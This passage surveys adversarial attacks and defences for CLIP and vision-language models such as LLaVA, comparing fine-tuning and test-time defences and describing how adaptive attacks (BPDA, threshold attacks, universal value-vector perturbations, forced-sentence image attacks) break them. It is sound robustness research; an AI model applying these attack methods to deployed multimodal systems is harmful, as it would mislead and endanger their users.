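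The names of the objects in the picture seem to provide most of the benefit of captions. In Waseda and colleagues' results, captions reduced to nouns do almost as well as full captions. The paper concludes that adjectives, adverbs, function words and word order all improve robustness, but noun-only captions keep none of these except the order of the nouns. Removing only the adjectives and adverbs also does more harm than removing everything but the nouns, so differences of a point or so may be chance. One exception is a dataset of textures, where removing the nouns raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%. This makes sense because its classes are textures such as "striped", not objects.

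QT-AFT's advantage shrinks in a larger model. With ViT-L/14 and 12 datasets, QT-AFT averaged 24.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 25.5% for FARE and 25.0% for TeCoA. PCAM distorts this comparison too, since FARE scored 48.0% there on both clean and attacked images. Excluding PCAM, QT-AFT averaged 24.3% and FARE 23.5%. QT-AFT also had the highest clean accuracy, at 57.2% compared with FARE's 54.5%.

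### Text as a set of fixed targets

In *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used only CLIP's text encoder, whose class embeddings served as fixed targets, or anchors, for the adversarial training of a separate image network. Because related classes have nearby anchors, a network that learns to place attacked photographs of lions near the "lion" anchor may also place photographs of tigers near the "tiger" anchor without having trained on any tigers.

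The method, called LAAT, trained poorly at first because CLIP's encodings of the class texts are all very similar, so using them as anchors left little room between classes. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the average cosine similarity between two encodings was between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on the encoder.

Li and colleagues spread the anchors out. They find the centre of the cluster, measure the angle $\theta_i$ between the centre and each anchor, and stretch every angle by the same factor, until the furthest anchor is at a right angle to the centre:

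$$\theta_i' = \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\max}} .$$

If the furthest anchor starts at 45 degrees, every angle doubles. Neighbours remain neighbours, but the average cosine drops to between 0.20 and 0.25.

LAAT was tested on groups of five classes that the network had not seen in training, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, robust accuracy was 27.9% with the original anchors and 32.7% with the stretched ones. A loss that only requires the correct anchor to be the closest raised it to 37.7%, and adding a term that keeps the features of clean and attacked images similar raised it to 40.1%. None of these changes adds any text, so they show that the same text can be nearly useless or fairly useful depending on the geometry of its embeddings.

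To see what happens without the text encoder, Li and colleagues replaced the text anchors with evenly spaced ones unrelated to the meaning of the classes. Robust accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.1% with the text anchors. The two results are not directly comparable, because a network with meaningless anchors cannot recognise a new class from its name, so it received one example image per class instead.

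The text seems to add little for classes included in training. When Li and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-100, the stretched text anchors and the evenly spaced ones gave similar robust accuracy. The text is useful because it gives the network targets for new classes.

Li and colleagues also report that LAAT far outperformed TeCoA when they trained ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and attacked it, both at 8/255. On STL-10, LAAT was 41.1% accurate and TeCoA 1.5%. They suggest that TeCoA may have failed because CLIP's class texts are so close together. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Schlarmann and colleagues later trained TeCoA successfully at 4/255 with the original class texts. The two studies also used different budgets, networks and training recipes, so it is unclear how much of LAAT's lead comes from its anchors. The ImageNet comparison used PGD rather than AutoAttack.

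### Text-guided attention and richer descriptions

Some methods use the text to locate the relevant part of an image. In *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026) map the regions that match the class text by multiplying the features of each image patch by the text's embedding. Adversarial perturbations shift this map. The paper's method, TGA-ZSR, fine-tunes CLIP so that the map of an attacked image resembles the original model's map of the clean image. A second loss term keeps the fine-tuned model's maps of clean images similar to the original model's.

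The attention maps used in TGA-ZSR sometimes highlight irrelevant regions. An extended version, Comp-TGA, therefore adds a second map, made by reversing the attention map for the text "This is not a photo of a [class]". Yu and colleagues report that TGA-ZSR improves zero-shot robust accuracy by 9.58% over earlier methods across 16 datasets, and that Comp-TGA improves it by 11.95%.

Waseda and colleagues found a different ranking using AutoAttack. At 4/255, TGA-ZSR averaged 10.3% accuracy on the 16 datasets other than ImageNet, compared with 21.8% for TeCoA and 22.4% for FARE. But this version of TGA-ZSR labelled only 0.2% of clean satellite photographs correctly, far worse than guessing, which suggests a fault in the training or the test and makes it hard to tell how robust the method is. TGA-ZSR also keeps the model close to the original CLIP, as FARE does without text, so a gain over TeCoA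 need not come from the text guidance.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, question the texts used to create the training attacks. They used PGD to alter photographs of six kinds of animal so that they matched "A photo of a [class]" less well, then measured how well the altered images matched richer descriptions, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill". The attack always lowered the match with the original text, but it lowered the match with the richer descriptions for only 64.8% of the images, and for 28.6% when the comparison also used separate regions of the image.

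Zhang and colleagues conclude from this only that attacks on a single phrase make poor training examples. It does not mean that richer descriptions protect CLIP, because the attacker had targeted a different text and could target the descriptions directly. An attack can also succeed while the match with the correct class rises, if the match with a wrong class rises more.

Their method, SAFT, attacks the average similarity to several descriptions $t_1, \dots, t_M$ of the correct class. A language model writes the descriptions, and a filter keeps those most relevant to the class, because language models sometimes invent properties. With $u$ for the image embedding and all embeddings scaled to length 1,

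$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} u\cdot t_m \;=\; u\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} t_m\Big),$$

so the descriptions act together as one average text vector. Zhang and colleagues report at least 3.85% higher average robust accuracy than earlier methods on 15 zero-shot datasets, with the second-highest clean accuracy. The size of the gain is close to that of QT-AFT over FARE.

### Adversarial training on web-scale data

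Fine-tuning on ImageNet exposes the encoder to a thousand classes, far fewer than CLIP's original training covered. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) suspected that this mismatch caused the loss of clean accuracy. They trained a new model, ΔCLIP, on adversarial images from the start, using DataComp-1B, a web-scale collection of images and captions.

The training uses CLIP's contrastive loss, but before each update, PGD alters the images so that they match the wrong captions. Wang and colleagues first trained the text encoder on clean data and then froze it. To save computation, they began with small images and two PGD steps, and ended with larger images and four steps. The model processed about 5.8 billion training samples, counting repeats, which is more than 2,000 times as many as FARE. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

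The following results use the same two APGD attacks as Schlarmann and colleagues, at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Dataset | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% / 42.5% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| ImageNet sketches | 54.2% / 34.3% | 56.7% / 30.9% | 68.3% / 57.4% |
| ObjectNet (household objects) | 39.6% / 13.1% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.3% / 42.9% |
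| Car models | 37.8% / 8.5% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.4% / 29.7% | 76.3% / 27.2% | 95.1% / 68.0% |
| Satellite photographs | 22.5% / 6.5% | 18.2% / 11.1% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

ΔCLIP is far more robust on every dataset except the satellite photographs. Its ImageNet result is zero-shot, whereas the other two models were fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs. The drop on car models is surprisingly small, so it would be useful to check it with a gradient-free attack.

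Wang and colleagues describe ΔCLIP's clean accuracy as comparable to or better than that of ordinary CLIP models. This is true on many datasets, but ΔCLIP uses ViT-H/14, a larger network than the ViT-L/14 models they compare it with. An undefended ViT-H/14 trained on the same data might do better, so it is unknown how much clean accuracy, if any, was lost to adversarial training. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, ΔCLIP scored 46.1% and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 70.8%. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's private training data tends to give its models an advantage on this set.

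ΔLLaVA is a version of LLaVA that uses ΔCLIP as its robust image encoder. Δ²LLaVA⁸ adds a second round of adversarial training, in which PGD alters the image by up to 8/255 to make the language model predict the wrong next word, and the model learns to predict the right one.

| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
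| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE⁴ | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. The second round helps at 8/255, especially on questions, but it lowers clean performance and makes captions slightly worse at 4/255. Applying the second round to a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder made the model fail completely.

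At 16/255, attempts to force an exact sentence succeeded 65.0% of the time against FARE⁴, 26.7% against TeCoA⁴ and 3.3% against Δ²LLaVA⁸. Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA⁴ was harder to control through the image than FARE⁴ because it makes little use of the image, so its lower rate is not clearly an advantage. Some of the perturbations against the Δ²LLaVA models seemed to contain fragments of the target sentence as visible writing, so the search had produced something like a typographic attack by itself. Wang and colleagues suggest adding typographic images to the training.

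### Comparison with adversarially trained standard networks

The robustness of CLIP-based models may come from their size and training data rather than from language, so testing the effect of language requires a baseline trained only on images and labels. One such baseline is the ResNet-50 used for comparison with part labels on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under an attack of size 4/255.

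| Model | Network | Training images | Text used | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, adversarially trained | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | None | 67.1% | 38.1% |
| FARE⁴ | ViT-L/14 | CLIP's 400 million, then ImageNet | Captions, before fine-tuning | 70.8% | 35.4% |
| TeCoA⁴ | ViT-L/14 | CLIP's 400 million, then ImageNet | Captions, then class names | 74.9% | 42.5% |
| ΔCLIP | ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | Captions | 74.8% | 60.0% |

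The ResNet-50 was tested against all of AutoAttack on 10,000 images, and the other models against only its two APGD components on 1,000. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on each of the last three robust accuracies is about 1.5 points.

FARE⁴ is slightly less robust than the ResNet-50, although its network is much larger and was pretrained on 400 million captioned images. It is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it did not use ImageNet's labels. TeCoA⁴, which did use them, scores about four points higher than the ResNet-50. Its larger network could explain that gap without any benefit from language.

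ΔCLIP's 22-point lead is much harder to dismiss, but the effect of captions can't be separated from that of a larger network, far more images, larger input images and longer training. Wang and colleagues compare it only with other CLIP models. They do report that adding a loss that trains the model to write captions improved both clean accuracy and robustness in early experiments, which is a hint that text contributes something.

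A more direct test would be to fine-tune one copy of an encoder on DataComp's images with FARE, and another on the same images with their captions. Comparing the two would show how much the text adds once both have enough data. FARE can train on any collection of images because its loss needs no labels.

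## Defences applied to CLIP when it is used

A test-time defence does extra computation on each image as it arrives and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. Adversarial fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. A test-time defence needs no labelled data or training run, and anyone who has downloaded a CLIP model can add it.

Such defences are hard to evaluate because they change the model's computation for each image, often by solving a small optimisation problem. If $\phi$ is the vision encoder and $\delta^*(x)$ is the correction that the defence computes for image $x$, the system classifies $\phi(x+\delta^*(x))$. A white-box attacker therefore needs the gradients of both $\delta^*$ and $\phi$.

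Evaluations often compute the perturbation on plain CLIP and then give the finished image to the defended system. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) calls this the standard white-box setting, assuming that attackers have the public model but don't know about the defence. This is in effect a transfer attack from the undefended model to the defended one, and it abandons Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should be secure even if the attacker knows how it works.

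Earlier work gives reason to distrust the results. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce et al., 2022) examined defences of this kind, which are "adaptive" in that they adjust to each image. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) cites that work as evidence that specially designed attacks can circumvent test-time defences, and lists this among the limitations of its own defence.

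### Test-time counterattacks

Xing and colleagues defend CLIP by adding a second perturbation to the image. The method, TTC, works as follows:

1. Encode the incoming image $x$, which may or may not carry an attack. Its embedding $\phi(x)$ serves as an anchor.
2. Add random noise $\delta^0$ of up to 4/255 per pixel value and measure how far the embedding moves, relative to its length:
$$\tau = \frac{\|\phi(x+\delta^0)-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}.$$
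3. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, stop and classify the noisy image.
4. Otherwise, use PGD to push the embedding as far from the anchor as possible, keeping the perturbation within 4/255.
5. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones more weight, and classify the image with this average added. With two steps, the weights are 1.6% for the noise, 11.7% for the first step and 86.7% for the second.

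CLIP uses the class texts only to classify the image after the counterattack. The counterattack uses no information about the correct class, so it can only move the image's embedding away from the position the attack gave it, which does not guarantee a correct classification.

The rule in step 3 relies on what Xing and colleagues call false stability. On 100 images from each dataset, noise of up to 4/255 moved the embeddings of attacked images unusually little, while stronger noise moved them disproportionately far. For clean images, the movement grew more steadily with the noise. A low $\tau$ therefore suggests an attack, and the threshold prevents most clean images from being counterattacked unnecessarily. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduced average robust accuracy from 39.2% to 18.1%, and raising it to 0.4 reduced average clean accuracy from 59.8% to 47.8%.

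The theory offered for false stability is less convincing than the measurements. Xing and colleagues argue that PGD takes the image to a place where the encoder responds very strongly in one direction, and that random noise barely touches that direction. But if $J$ is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives and each noise value has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared movement of the embedding is approximately

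$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J n\|_2^2 = \sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2 .$$

A stronger response in one direction increases this sum unless the response in other directions shrinks by more. This argument therefore does not explain false stability, though the effect may be real.

The table gives average accuracy over 16 datasets under ten-step PGD. TTC used two counterattack steps at the smaller budget and five at the larger. TTE, an older method, averages the predictions for nine flipped and cropped copies of the image. The last two rows are for CLIP models that Xing and colleagues trained on adversarial images made with the same budget as the attack.

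| Defence | Clean, 1/255 setting | Attacked, 1/255 | Clean, 4/255 setting | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 0.1% |
| Random noise only | 61.6% | 3.9% | 61.6% | 0.1% |
| TTE | 61.8% | 33.3% | 61.8% | 7.8% |
| TTC | 59.8% | 39.2% | 56.0% | 20.6% |
| TeCoA | 40.3% | 26.5% | 35.6% | 10.0% |
| FARE | 51.0% | 20.0% | 46.2% | 3.7% |

TTC looks better than adversarial fine-tuning in every column, but the attacker had complete information about the fine-tuned models and did not know about TTC. The fine-tuned models are also weak examples of adversarial fine-tuning. Xing and colleagues trained them on TinyImageNet with two PGD steps. Schlarmann and colleagues trained their FARE model, which has a larger encoder, on the full ImageNet, and it kept 32.4% accuracy at 4/255 on a similar range of datasets.

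Clean accuracy fell more on ImageNet than on average, from 59.7% to 49.4% with two counterattack steps and to 34.0% with five. The right number of steps depends on the strength of the attack, which the user does not know. Xing and colleagues recommend at most three steps.

TTC can also protect a fine-tuned model. At 1/255, it raised FARE's robust accuracy from 20.0% to 33.9%, but TeCoA's only from 26.5% to 29.1%. Xing and colleagues think this is because adversarial fine-tuning makes the encoder much less sensitive to small pixel changes, and the counterattack depends on that sensitivity. For the same reason, they had to calculate $\tau$ with the original encoder.

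The paper doesn't report how much running time the counterattack adds. With two steps, an image that triggers the counterattack needs at least four forward passes through the vision encoder and two backward passes, compared with one forward pass for plain CLIP.

### An attacker who knows about the counterattack

Xing and colleagues outline an adaptive attack in their appendix. The attacker imitates the counterattack with a single gradient step of size $\eta$ and runs PGD on the loss of the result:

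$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\Big(\phi\big(x'+\delta^0+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\|\phi(x'+\delta^0)-\phi(x')\|_2\big),\,y\Big).$$

They say this may break the defence but report no results, so TTC's robust accuracy against an attacker who knows about it is unknown.

It may be easier to attack the threshold. An attacker could add a term to the loss that rewards a high $\tau$, much as ADC added the reconstruction error of a context check. If $\tau$ exceeds 0.2, TTC adds only random noise, which on its own left CLIP with 3.9% accuracy at 1/255. The attacker would have to keep the noise from undoing the attack, but could do this by averaging gradients over many random draws.

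Later variants of TTC keep the generous assumption that the attacker is unaware of the defence, though some report better results. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) varies the directions of the counterattack and reports 9.80% higher average robust accuracy than TTC under PGD. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports a gain of 52.41 percentage points over plain CLIP at 1/255, and states that the attacker is unaware of the defence. *Beyond False Stability* changes the rule for when to intervene. Some of these papers also use AutoAttack, but a stronger attack is not a much better test if it is still computed on the model without the defence.

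### Tuning the prompt over many views

Test-time prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" in the text prompt with a few learned vectors, which it adjusts separately for each test image. This moves the boundaries between classes without changing the image's embedding.

The original version, TPT, makes many randomly cropped, resized and flipped copies of the image, called views. It keeps the views on which CLIP is most confident, averages their predictions, and adjusts the prompt to make the average more confident. Confidence is measured by entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. For $N$ views with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_N$ and average $\bar p$,

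$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} H(p_n) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \mathrm{KL}(p_n\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The first term is the average uncertainty of the individual views, and the second is their disagreement. If one view gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 10%, and another gives the reverse, the entropy of their average is 0.693, of which 0.325 comes from the views' own uncertainty and 0.368 from their disagreement. Reducing the disagreement pushes the views towards a common answer, which is harmful if the attack has fooled many of them.

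*R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops the second term and makes CLIP's prediction for each view more confident separately. It then combines the predictions, giving more weight to views that appear reliable.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, use text more heavily. Their method, RITA, compares 64 views with four learned prompts for each class, and draws on class descriptions written by a language model. It measures the fit by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of vectors to another:

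$$d_k = \min_{T}\; \sum_{n,m} T_{nm}\,\big(1-\cos(x_n, z_k^m)\big) - \lambda\, h(T).$$

Here $x_n$ is the embedding of view $n$, $z_k^m$ is prompt $m$ for class $k$, and $T_{nm}$ is the share of the match assigned to that pair. The entropy term $h(T)$ spreads the match out. For each class, RITA adds a second cost for the distance from views of earlier images it confidently assigned to that class, then predicts the class with the lowest total cost. The formula gives every view the same total weight, so a fooled view still counts in full, although Zhu and colleagues say the matching reduces the influence of such views.

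The next table gives averages over eight datasets with CLIP's ViT-B/16. The paper states the budget as 1.0, presumably meaning 1/255. DI is a version of PGD that randomly resizes and pads the image while searching for the perturbation.

| Method | Clean | PGD | DI | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | not reported |
| Average over views, no tuning | 61.1% | 51.6% | 45.7% | not reported |
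| TPT | 61.7% | 39.3% | 40.7% | 1.52 |
| R-TPT | 61.1% | 50.5% | 44.2% | 1.70 |
| RITA | 62.0% | 52.7% | 46.2% | 1.76 |

Simply averaging the predictions over the views does better than R-TPT and almost as well as RITA. Nearly all the robustness therefore comes from the views, and the work with text adds about one percentage point.

The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence, which matters especially for defences that use views of the image. PGD fits its perturbation to the exact position of every pixel in the full image, so cropping or flipping the image makes the perturbation less effective. An attacker who expected this could average gradients over random views, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomised defences, to find one perturbation that works on most of them. DI does this in part and requires no knowledge of the defence. It is a weaker attack than PGD on plain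 CLIP, yet it lowered the accuracy of the three most robust methods by about six more points than PGD did.

An attacker could also exploit RITA's store of earlier views. If RITA confidently assigns an attacked image to the wrong class, it may keep views of that image as examples of the class and use them to classify later images. Zhu and colleagues say they processed each test image without access to the others, which is hard to reconcile with storing views from earlier images.

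Using multiple views also makes fine-tuned models more robust. For FARE, average robust accuracy rose from 23.3% to 39.9% with plain averaging, 40.0% with R-TPT and 41.0% with RITA. Inference takes a lot of compute because the vision encoder processes 64 views instead of one image. Prompt tuning also requires re-encoding the text of every class for each image.

### Purifying the embedding

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purifies the embedding, leaving the pixels and the prompt unchanged. Purification moves a suspicious input towards the region where clean inputs normally lie. Earlier methods purified the pixels with an image generator, which can take thousands of times as long as running CLIP.

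CLIPure uses a prompt with no class name, "a photo of a.", to estimate how normal an image's embedding is. One version, CLIPure-Cos, takes ten gradient steps meant to increase the cosine between the image's embedding $z$ and the prompt's embedding $b$. The other, CLIPure-Diff, uses a part of the image generator DALL-E 2 that models which image embeddings go with a given text.

The first three rows below give the paper's original results against the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, an evaluation it described as adaptive. The next two rows come from a correction that Zhang and colleagues later added in an appendix.

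| Test | CLIPure-Cos | CLIPure-Diff |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, APGD, 4/255 | 72.6% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, APGD, 8/255 | 91.1% | 88.0% |
| 13 other datasets, APGD, 4/255 | 67.4% | 63.3% |
| Same 13 datasets, Square Attack, 8/255 | 3.6% | 59.9% |
| BPDA | not reported | 0.1% |
| Running time compared with CLIP | 1.14 times | 27.78 times |

The original figures reflected gradient masking caused by a software setting in the evaluation, not by the defence. Each purification step is a gradient step, so an attacker needs the derivative of a gradient. The evaluation code did not keep the information needed to calculate it, so APGD searched with an incomplete gradient.

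The original results contained warning signs. CLIPure-Diff was slightly more accurate on car models under perturbations of 4/255 than of 2/255, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to randomness. On ImageNet, CLIPure-Cos lost less than four points of accuracy under an attack that reduced plain CLIP's accuracy to zero. The original evaluation did not include a black-box attack, which would have exposed the problem. The paper's abstract still gives the original figures.

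The geometry helps explain why CLIPure-Cos gives so little protection. Each step adds a combination of $z$ and $b$, so the final embedding has the form $\alpha z + \beta b$. Its score for a class with text embedding $t_k$ is proportional to

$$\alpha\, z\cdot t_k + \beta\, b\cdot t_k .$$

According to Zhang and colleagues, the blank text lies in the middle of the class texts, so the second term is similar for every class. If $\alpha$ is positive, the ranking of the classes hardly changes. They also found that the large steps make the embedding swing back and forth, so it ends near its original direction after an even number of steps. This preserves clean accuracy, but an attacked embedding also ends up near where the attacker put it. Even an attack computed on plain CLIP would probably have succeeded.

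CLIPure-Diff does change the result, since it withstood Square Attack on most images. But it draws new random noise at every step, which may disrupt an attack that searches by comparing scores. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0.1%, and Zhang and colleagues now consider both versions of CLIPure fundamentally vulnerable to white-box attacks. Their claim that CLIPure-Diff is far more robust to Square Attack than FARE and TeCoA is also doubtful. The new comparison lists both fine-tuned models at 73.5% clean accuracy, the same as CLIPure-Cos, but the paper's earlier table lists them at 61.1% and 54.2%, so the test may have loaded the wrong weights.

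### Comparisons by other groups

Other groups have tested several of these defences while introducing their own. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), R-TPT was 60.0% accurate on attacked ImageNet images and TTC 35.8%, compared with 0.6% for plain CLIP. R-TPT's lead was larger on CIFAR-10, at 82.1% against 18.4%. Averaging over a few views is less reliable against stronger attacks. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) found that TTE's robust accuracy fell below 10% by 4/255 and almost to zero at 16/255, which agrees with the 7.8% that Xing and colleagues measured at 4/255.

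These comparisons rank the defences but do not replace attacks designed against each one. *ATAC* (2025), another defence based on augmented views, claims some robustness under an adaptive attack. If attacks by other groups confirm this, ATAC would be an important exception to the pattern set by CLIPure.

Xing, TTC's first author, has since returned to defending CLIP through training. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), Xing, Wang and colleagues fine-tune CLIP on adversarial versions of a million captioned web images. They call adversarial fine-tuning "still the most straightforward and effective method" for making such models robust.

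## Language models that answer questions about images

CLIP can only compare an image with texts that somebody has already written. A large vision-language model writes its own text, so a user can ask what is in a photograph, where something is, or what a sign says. Most such models have three parts. A vision encoder $\phi$, often CLIP's, turns each patch of the image into a vector. A connector $W$ converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives them together with the question $q$ and produces the answer $a$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

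$$P(a \mid x, q) = \prod_t P\big(a_t \mid a_{<t},\, q,\, W(\phi(x))\big).$$

The image $x$ affects the answer only through its embedding $\phi(x)$. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog until its embedding equals that of a photograph of a train, the language model must give the answers it would give for the train. A larger language model can't correct this, because its input contains no information about the dog. In practice the embeddings match only approximately, and the question also carries some information, since "What colour is the bus?" implies that there is a bus. Any resistance from the language model has to come from these two sources.

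### Early captioning and question-answering models

Some systems have to locate an object before they describe it, which might make them harder to fool. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested this with white-box attacks on three models.

Xu and colleagues attacked DenseCap, which proposes regions of an image and writes a caption for each. Their attack left the regions in place and tried to give every one the same false caption. They tested each of five target captions on 1,000 images. In 99.65% of attempts, at least one of the five most confident captions roughly matched the target. In one example, DenseCap still located the plates on a table but labelled them all "a window on a building".

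The other two models answer questions using attention, which gives more weight to the parts of the image relevant to the question. MCB uses the same network for every question, while N2NMN assembles a new one from modules each time. On 100 hand-picked questions with plausible wrong answers, both models gave the attacker's answer every time. The attack also moved their attention. For a question about a stop sign, for example, MCB attended to a street sign instead and reported a one-way sign.

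Xu and colleagues allowed large perturbations, with a root-mean-square change of up to 20, presumably on the 0–255 scale. An L∞ budget of 8/255 limits that change to at most 8.

The models' knowledge of language limited which wrong answers an attacker could force. When the target answer made no sense for the question, such as a number in reply to "what colour", the attack succeeded only 7.8% of the time against MCB and 4.6% against N2NMN. But blocking the target answer didn't restore the correct one. When MCB was asked "What animal is next to the man?" and the attack's target was "partly", its top answer was "yes", with a probability of 4.2%.

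### Four encoders with the same language model

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) built four models that all use Vicuna 7B as the language model and differ only in the vision encoder. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with captions, DINOv2 on images alone, and the fourth encoder on labelled ImageNet images. They attacked each model with 100 steps of white-box APGD at 8/255, on 1,000 examples per dataset. COCO captions are scored with CIDEr, and VQAv2 scores are percentages. The last column divides the attacked VQAv2 score by the clean one.

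| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked | Share of VQAv2 score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 116.4 | 6.3 | 73.9 | 27.6 | 37% |
| SigLIP | 118.7 | 7.3 | 74.5 | 30.4 | 41% |
| DINOv2 | 104.8 | 2.1 | 64.8 | 22.5 | 35% |
| ImageNet labels | 101.6 | 2.7 | 68.4 | 20.8 | 30% |

The encoders trained on captions score higher under attack, but they also score higher on clean images. CLIP leads DINOv2 by 5.1 points on attacked VQAv2 images. If CLIP had kept the same share of its clean score as DINOv2 did, it would still have led by 3.2 points, so only about two points of the lead reflect greater robustness. The order reverses on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Although DINOv2 and the ImageNet encoder had slightly lower clean scores there, both scored 10.2 under attack, compared with 9.5 for SigLIP and 8.2 for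 CLIP.

Even these small differences may disappear under a better attack. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced the VQAv2 accuracy of a similar LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder to 0.0% at 4/255, half the budget used here. An attack that leaves 27.6% accuracy at 8/255 has therefore missed many adversarial images, and the ranking may partly reflect how well APGD worked on each encoder. The encoders also differ in the amount and variety of their training images, to which Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute CLIP's and SigLIP's advantage under weaker attacks.

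They varied three other parts of the design:

- **Resolution.** Larger input images doubled the attacked caption score with CLIP, from 6.3 to 12.5, but slightly lowered its VQAv2 score. With SigLIP, captions got slightly worse and VQAv2 answers slightly better.
- **Size of the language model.** Replacing Vicuna 7B with the 13B version raised the attacked VQAv2 score from 26.7% to 33.6% but lowered the caption score from 12.5 to 7.0. The clean VQAv2 score also rose, from 70.0% to 75.4%.
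- **Two encoders.** Bhagwatkar and colleagues paired DINOv2 with CLIP and altered only the image that DINOv2 received. The caption score fell from 113.8 to 6.0, even though CLIP was still supplying a correct description of the scene. With SigLIP as the partner, 25.2 out of 125.9 remained.

The most surprising result is that a second encoder did not compensate for the corrupted one. The language model had not been trained to determine which encoder was more reliable. A real attacker would also alter the image to mislead both encoders.

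Changing the prompt seemed to help more. Models gave better captions of attacked images when the prompt mentioned that the image might be adversarial. A random string at the start of the prompt worked almost as well, so the warning probably contributed little. The attacker seems to have computed each perturbation for the original prompt, in which case any change of wording would weaken the attack. An attacker who expected this could optimise over many prompts, or ignore the text and attack the encoder directly.

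### One perturbation for every image and question

*Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents VEV-UAP, a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern that the attacker adds to any image. The attack uses neither the question nor the language model.

Kim and colleagues first looked for the weakest point in the encoder. In each layer of a vision transformer, query and key vectors determine how much weight each patch gives to the others, and value vectors carry the content that the weights mix. The researchers perturbed images to disrupt one of these components at a time, and measured the cosine similarity between the language model's final internal state before and after. In LLaVA-1.5, disrupting the value vectors of the middle layers lowered the similarity to 0.41, while no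 other combination of component and layers lowered it below 0.75. Value vectors stand out much less in other models. In InstructBLIP, disrupting the middle layers gave a similarity of 0.733 for value vectors and 0.730 for query vectors.

The attack then looks for the pattern that changes these value vectors most, on average, over a set of images $\mathcal{X}$ and a group of middle layers $L$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}||L|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\sum_{l \in L} \mathrm{Loss}\big(V_l(x),\, V_l(x+\delta)\big).$$

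Kim and colleagues used 200,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16/255, twice that of the encoder comparison. The arrows in the table go from clean to attacked scores. In the last column, a caption counts as changed if the cosine similarity between its text embedding and that of the original caption is below 0.7. By this measure, 7% to 25% of captions changed when the same model was asked twice about a clean image.

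| Model | Encoder | Language model | VQAv2 | ScienceQA | Captions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | Vicuna 13B | 80.0 → 0.3 | 73.4 → 0.7 | 95.3% |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | Vicuna 13B | 75.6 → 46.8 | 54.3 → 44.6 | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen's own | Qwen2.5 7B | 78.8 → 42.8 | 76.0 → 66.3 | 98.7% |

A score of 0.3 is lower than a model would get by guessing without looking at the image. Many VQAv2 questions have a yes-or-no answer, and ScienceQA is multiple choice, so guessing would score far more than 1% on both. The pattern must have stopped LLaVA-1.5 from giving usable answers.

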